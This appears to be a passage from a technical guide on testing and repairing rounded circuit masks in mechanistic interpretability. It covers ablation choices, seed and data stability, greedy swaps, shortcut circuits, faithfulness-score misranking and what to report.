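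To test stability, ten masks were trained with different size penalties. The features in the smaller circuits were nearly always in the larger ones too, unlike the earlier example with heads A, B and C, where the best single head was not part of the best pair. When circuits are nested, a single ranking could work for several budgets, and a moderate change of cutoff would add or drop features without replacing the rest.

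The test varied the penalty, but the report doesn't describe repeated runs with different seeds. If all ten masks started from similar gate values, they may have settled on the same one of several possible circuits. The 20 runs by Chen and colleagues show that starting values can matter a lot, though for edges in a much smaller model. Features may also have fewer substitutes than edges, because there are autoencoders only every ten layers or so and information has to pass through each of them to reach the output.

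## Testing and repairing the rounded set

Most checks of a rounded mask need only a few more passes over several hundred prompts, with no further training. The results show which gates to repair.

### Scoring the mask before and after rounding

The researcher needs three separate sets of prompts: one to train the mask, one to choose the cutoff and make repairs, and one to compute the final score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use 100 prompts for each purpose in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, a study of how well faithfulness scores rank circuits.

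The first check is to run the hard and soft masks on the same prompts with the same ablation. In the six-head example, the soft mask has a loss of 0.07, and a cutoff of 0.5 gives a hard mask with a loss of 0.40. If training used random gates, the soft score also depends on the noise, so the researcher should say whether it is an average over several draws or the score of the noise-free mask.

Using the same prompts for both masks removes the variation between easy and hard prompts from the comparison. If the difference in loss varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average difference over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 0.02. A gap of 0.33 then clearly comes from rounding, but a gap of 0.01 could be chance. Geng and colleagues estimate this kind of uncertainty by resampling the prompts 10,000 times, keeping the two circuits' scores on each prompt together.

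The score of random sets of the same size and the circuit's score under a different ablation both help to put the hard mask's score in context. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library that computes both, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used a gradient-based method to find circuits for two tasks in each of six models. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with its values on a corrupted input, all 12 circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.91. Under zero ablation, the same circuits' faithfulness ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. The lowest was a circuit for the name task in Gemma-2-2B, which had scored 1.00 with corrupted inputs.

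### Finding the undecided gates

The researcher next counts the gates that ended far from both 0 and 1, then moves the cutoff and lists which heads enter or leave the set. In the six-head example, these are heads 3, 4 and 5, the only ones with gates between 0.1 and 0.9. The list is more useful than the count because it shows which heads to test individually.

With only three undecided heads, the researcher can test every combination. Heads 1 and 2 stay in throughout:

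| Undecided heads kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.09 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.21 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.08 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.08 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.08 |

Heads 3 and 4 duplicate each other, so keeping both is hardly better than keeping one. Head 5 has the lowest score of the three but is the most useful. Its signal is so strong that a gate of 0.38 let through as much as the soft mask needed. Heads 1, 2 and 5 are enough to meet the target loss of 0.10, whereas choosing heads in order of score took five.

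Ten undecided gates would give 1,024 combinations, which is still practical for a small model. Twenty would give over a million.

### Repeating the search

To find out how much of the circuit depends on chance, the researcher trains several masks with different random seeds on the same prompts, then several with the same seed on different samples of prompts. Changing both at once would mix the two sources of variation.

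CircuitKIT measures the effect of the data sample by computing the intersection over union of the selected sets and the Spearman correlation of the scores, which compares the rankings without a cutoff. If the rankings agree closely but the sets don't, rounding has probably turned similar masks into different sets. The correlation can be misleading for large masks, because most edges rank far below any sensible cutoff and their order can dominate the result.

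For the 12 circuits, Seth and colleagues report average overlaps between 0.80 and 0.92. These look better than the 0.5 to 0.7 that Bhaskar and colleagues found for edge masks across seeds, but the circuits are much larger. They keep about 70% of the heads and blocks, for example 371 of 528 in Llama 3.2-1B. Two random sets that each keep a share $p$ of the components have an expected overlap of roughly

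$$J_{\text{chance}}=\frac{p}{2-p},$$

which is 0.54 for $p=0.7$ and 0.013 for a circuit with 2.5% of the edges.

One way to correct for this is to convert each overlap into the share of members that two circuits have in common, then measure how far that share lies between chance and complete agreement. An overlap of 0.80 means that the circuits share 89% of their members. Chance would give 70%, so the share is 63% of the way from chance to complete agreement. An overlap of 0.92 gives 86%. The edge masks of Bhaskar and colleagues give 66% to 82%, almost the same range. The comparison is rough, because one study varied the data and the other varied the seed, and Seth and colleagues used only three samples.

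Circuits that share few edges may still work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC three times on separate samples of a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet across the five models tested, a circuit's accuracy on another run's data was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own data.

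The same study found that keeping the edges chosen by a majority of runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. A researcher can do this with trained masks too, but should score the combined set again, because if three runs pick three different heads for the same job, the majority vote keeps none of them.

### Swapping, adding and removing

The repair that takes the least compute is swapping members near the cutoff. Suppose size matching has kept heads 1, 2 and 3 in the six-head example, with a loss of 0.22. Replacing head 3 with head 4 leaves the loss unchanged, but replacing it with head 5 lowers the loss to 0.09, so two tests find the better circuit.

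Greedy adding starts from a set that is too small and adds the component that lowers the loss most. Starting from heads 1 and 2, it tests the other four and adds head 5. Greedy removal starts from a set that is too large and drops the component whose removal raises the loss least, as long as the circuit still meets the target. Starting from the top five, it drops head 3, then head 4, and stops because removing any of the remaining three would raise the loss above 0.10. The removal takes 12 tests. Both methods score the actual sets, whereas one-at-a-time rounding of coin-flip gates scores averages over random draws.

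Greedy adding can miss components that help only together. In the earlier model with heads that write 2 and −1, neither head is worth adding to an empty circuit. Greedy removal avoids this problem in that model because it starts with both heads, and dropping either one makes the result worse. In a large model, removal takes more tests than adding because most of the components have to be removed.

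The number of sets to test depends heavily on which changes the search allows:

| Changes tested in one round | Circuit of 26 of 144 heads | Circuit of 1,100 of 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|
| swap one of the ten members just above the cutoff with one of the ten components just below | 100 | 100 |
| add or remove any one component | 144 | 32,491 |
| swap any member with any non-member | 3,068 | about 34.5 million |

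For an edge mask, testing takes little compute only if it is limited to the short list of scores near the cutoff. That list can miss a useful component whose score was still 0.02 after training, such as the negative head in the volume-control example.

*TSENOR* (2025) measures the effect of such a repair on a different kind of mask, one that removes individual weights from a model under a fixed pattern, such as keeping two of every four weights along both the rows and the columns of a matrix. Rounding each entry separately could break the pattern, so the method selects entries greedily and then improves the selection by local search, which reduced the rounding error by about a further 50%. It is unclear how much local search would help with circuits, because heads interact through later layers in ways that a weight-selection problem may not capture.

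### Sampling whole masks

Another repair is to draw many hard masks at random, using the soft gates as probabilities, and keep the one with the lowest loss. The gates are only used to generate candidates here, so they don't have to be true probabilities of belonging to the circuit, which a plain sigmoid mask doesn't provide.

In the six-head example, a draw contains exactly heads 1, 2 and 5 with probability

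$$0.97\times0.91\times0.55\times0.58\times0.38\times0.93\approx0.10 .$$

Twenty draws have an 88% chance of including this circuit, and 50 draws have a chance of over 99%. The method works because only three gates are undecided. With 20 gates at 0.5, any one combination turns up about once in a million draws, so sampling might find a good circuit but probably not the best one.

Every repair that compares many sets can favour a lucky one, which is why the final score has to come from the test prompts.

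### Training a little longer with hard gates

If the undecided gates are too numerous to test, the researcher can continue training from the soft mask's parameters with a straight-through estimator.

Suppose the six-head mask switches to hard gates with a cutoff of 0.5 and a size penalty of 0.02 per head, and the gradients match the true effect of each flip. Training starts with heads 1 and 2 open. Head 3 opens next because its parameter is closest to the cutoff. Head 5 then opens because it lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.08. With head 5 open, head 3 lowers the loss by only 0.01, which is less than its penalty, so it closes again. The final circuit is heads 1, 2 and 5.

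Straight-through gradients are less accurate in practice, so this final phase needs its own learning rate and penalty, and a record of the mask that does best on validation prompts. It takes a fraction of the compute of a full training run, whereas swapping needs only test passes.

### Refitting the output scale

Rescaling the circuit's logits, as in the weight-sparse study, takes almost no compute. If the full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the circuit gives it 0.7, multiplying the circuit's logits by 2.59 raises the circuit's probability to 0.9.

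The same multiplier makes mistakes worse. On another prompt where the model gives 0.9, the circuit might give only 0.4. Applying the 2.59 multiplier lowers that to 0.26 and raises the divergence from 0.55 to 0.92. Refitting can therefore repair a circuit whose errors are mostly in scale, but it doesn't bring back a missing head.

### A low loss on a nonsense task

A hard mask can pass all these checks without describing what the model does. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a replication of the weight-sparse study. On matching pronouns to names and on a simplified name task, it reproduced the main result that models with mostly zero weights usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model with the same task loss. On a third task, predicting question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

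The replication then changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this rule from ordinary text. Mask training still found a circuit of about 30 components that followed it with over 95% accuracy. That is more than the ten or so needed for the real pronoun task, but still very few.

This matters because *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* presents it as an advantage of its learned masks that they find much smaller circuits than gradient-based scoring at every loss target, but a search over enough subsets can produce a small circuit that the model never uses. Tsayag and Lindenbaum showed the same power of selection in a different setting, where masks over random weights classified images with 88% accuracy.

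The pruned circuits also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, an attention head in one pronoun circuit attended from the last word back to the name. Pruning removed the parts that steer this attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still succeeded because its remaining parts responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In another circuit, a component that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning.

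### Passing the loss target and failing elsewhere

The most direct test in the replication used prompts of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next word is "him", referring to Leo. All the training prompts had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by finding the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The second method is a shortcut that always fails when both names have the same gender.

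The replication trained 100 masks with different random seeds and data orders, and 77 met the loss target of 0.15. Many of the 77 gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0 on same-gender prompts, whereas the full model got 81% of those prompts right. A held-out set of opposite-gender prompts would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut works on those too. Test prompts need to include cases where plausible shortcuts give different answers.

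Normalisation may explain part of the failure. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final rescaling amplifies what remains. A few components that each write a weak signal for the right answer can then have a strong effect. To prevent this, the replication saved the scaling factors from the full model and used them in the pruned one.

Freezing the factors this way made circuits much larger at the same loss. It improved the results on same-gender prompts in a model with a residual stream of 3,072 numbers but worsened them in one with 1,024. All 100 runs on each model shared one set of tuned settings, which may have suited one model and not the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether freezing helps in general.

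The replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. It concludes that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have had about 100 more components.

### Ablating only some of the rest

One reply to the replication proposes a stronger test, which is to remove only some of the components outside the circuit. If the circuit is sufficient, the output should not change in this case either. Removing all of them at once lets the search benefit from removals whose effects cancel out.

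For a constructed example, let heads A and B each write 1 and head D write −1, so the full model's output is 1. The circuit containing only B also outputs 1, and full ablation gives it a perfect score. Partial ablation gives a different picture:

| Heads removed | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| A | 0 |
| D | 2 |
| A and D | 1 |

If a test picks one of these four cases at random, the average squared error is 0.5. The circuit passed the usual test only because it removed A and D together.

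Each random draw adds one pass over the test prompts. An adversarial version searches for the subset whose removal does the most damage. This is stricter, but it can break a sound circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts. The reply therefore suggests making the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch. It also argues that this kind of ablation doesn't require freezing the normalisation.

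### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A repair uses the faithfulness score to judge which circuit is better. Geng and colleagues tested whether the score ranks circuits correctly by comparing pairs of equal size. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with better faithfulness on validation prompts gave the full model's answer less often than the other circuit on test prompts. For a task about years, they instead compared how often the circuits gave a valid answer. They used corrupted-input ablation throughout.

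One of their methods, Edge-SP, learns a mask over edges and rounds it by keeping the top $k$. They ran it with 30 seeds per task on four tasks in pretrained models, including the name task. The figures use the KL divergence as the faithfulness score. The last column is the product of the two before it, so any pair that the score did not misrank counts as zero.

| Ablation used for the faithfulness score | Misranked pairs | Average loss in misranked pairs | Average loss over all pairs |
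|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted inputs | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 0.3 points |
| mean | 18.8% | 4.25 points | 0.8 points |
| zero | 42.9% | 11.75 points | 5.0 points |

The 11.75-point loss is large, but it applies only to misranked pairs under zero ablation. The comparison also puts zero ablation at a disadvantage, because the test of which circuit is better uses corrupted inputs. When the score and the test both used corrupted inputs, choosing circuits by score rarely led to a large loss.

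Some misrankings also occur because matching a whole distribution is different from giving the right answer. This can't explain all of them, because the logit difference and a probability difference produced similar misranking rates. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across four discovery methods, and in 144 of those it was worse by at least five points.

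Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the altered inputs that a circuit receives during the test. They chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both validation and test prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the places that received replaced signals, typically the inputs to a single head or MLP. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows only that these inputs can change the ranking. It doesn't provide a new score, because a restored signal may carry information that the circuit should have computed itself.

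A good score doesn't guarantee that a circuit will suit other uses either. On a yes-or-no question task in Llama-3.2-3B, Seth and colleagues removed the 30% of the model that each of ten scoring methods ranked lowest. Methods with higher faithfulness under corrupted inputs tended to leave the model less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.78. They caution that this result comes from one model, one task and one seed.

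### Testing edges or whole heads

The score also depends on which edges the test keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any head or MLP with at least one selected edge. The source-level test can therefore restore connections that rounding removed.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared edge-level and source-level accuracy for the edges that ACDC had selected in all five input groups. Across the five models, this shared core's accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The increase ranged from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest.

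The number of added edges can be very large. In one of the artificial models that Geng and colleagues used, the known circuit had 30 listed edges, and keeping every outgoing connection of its parts raised the total to 587.

A source-level test can therefore hide most of the discretisation gap for an edge mask. If rounding wrongly removes nine of a head's ten useful edges, the test restores them. For a mask over whole heads, the two tests are the same.

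### What to report

For a circuit that comes from a trained mask, a report should state:

- the gate formula, the final temperature, the rounding rule and the resulting number of components;
- the ablation, the measure, and whether the test kept single edges or whole heads;
- the soft and hard scores on the same held-out prompts, with the score of random sets of equal size;
- how many gates ended between 0.1 and 0.9, and which components enter or leave at nearby cutoffs;
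- the overlap between seeds and between data samples, with the number of runs and the overlap expected by chance;
- every repair or refit, with the number of sets compared and the score before and after;
- the results on prompts that separate the claimed mechanism from likely shortcuts, and under random partial ablation.
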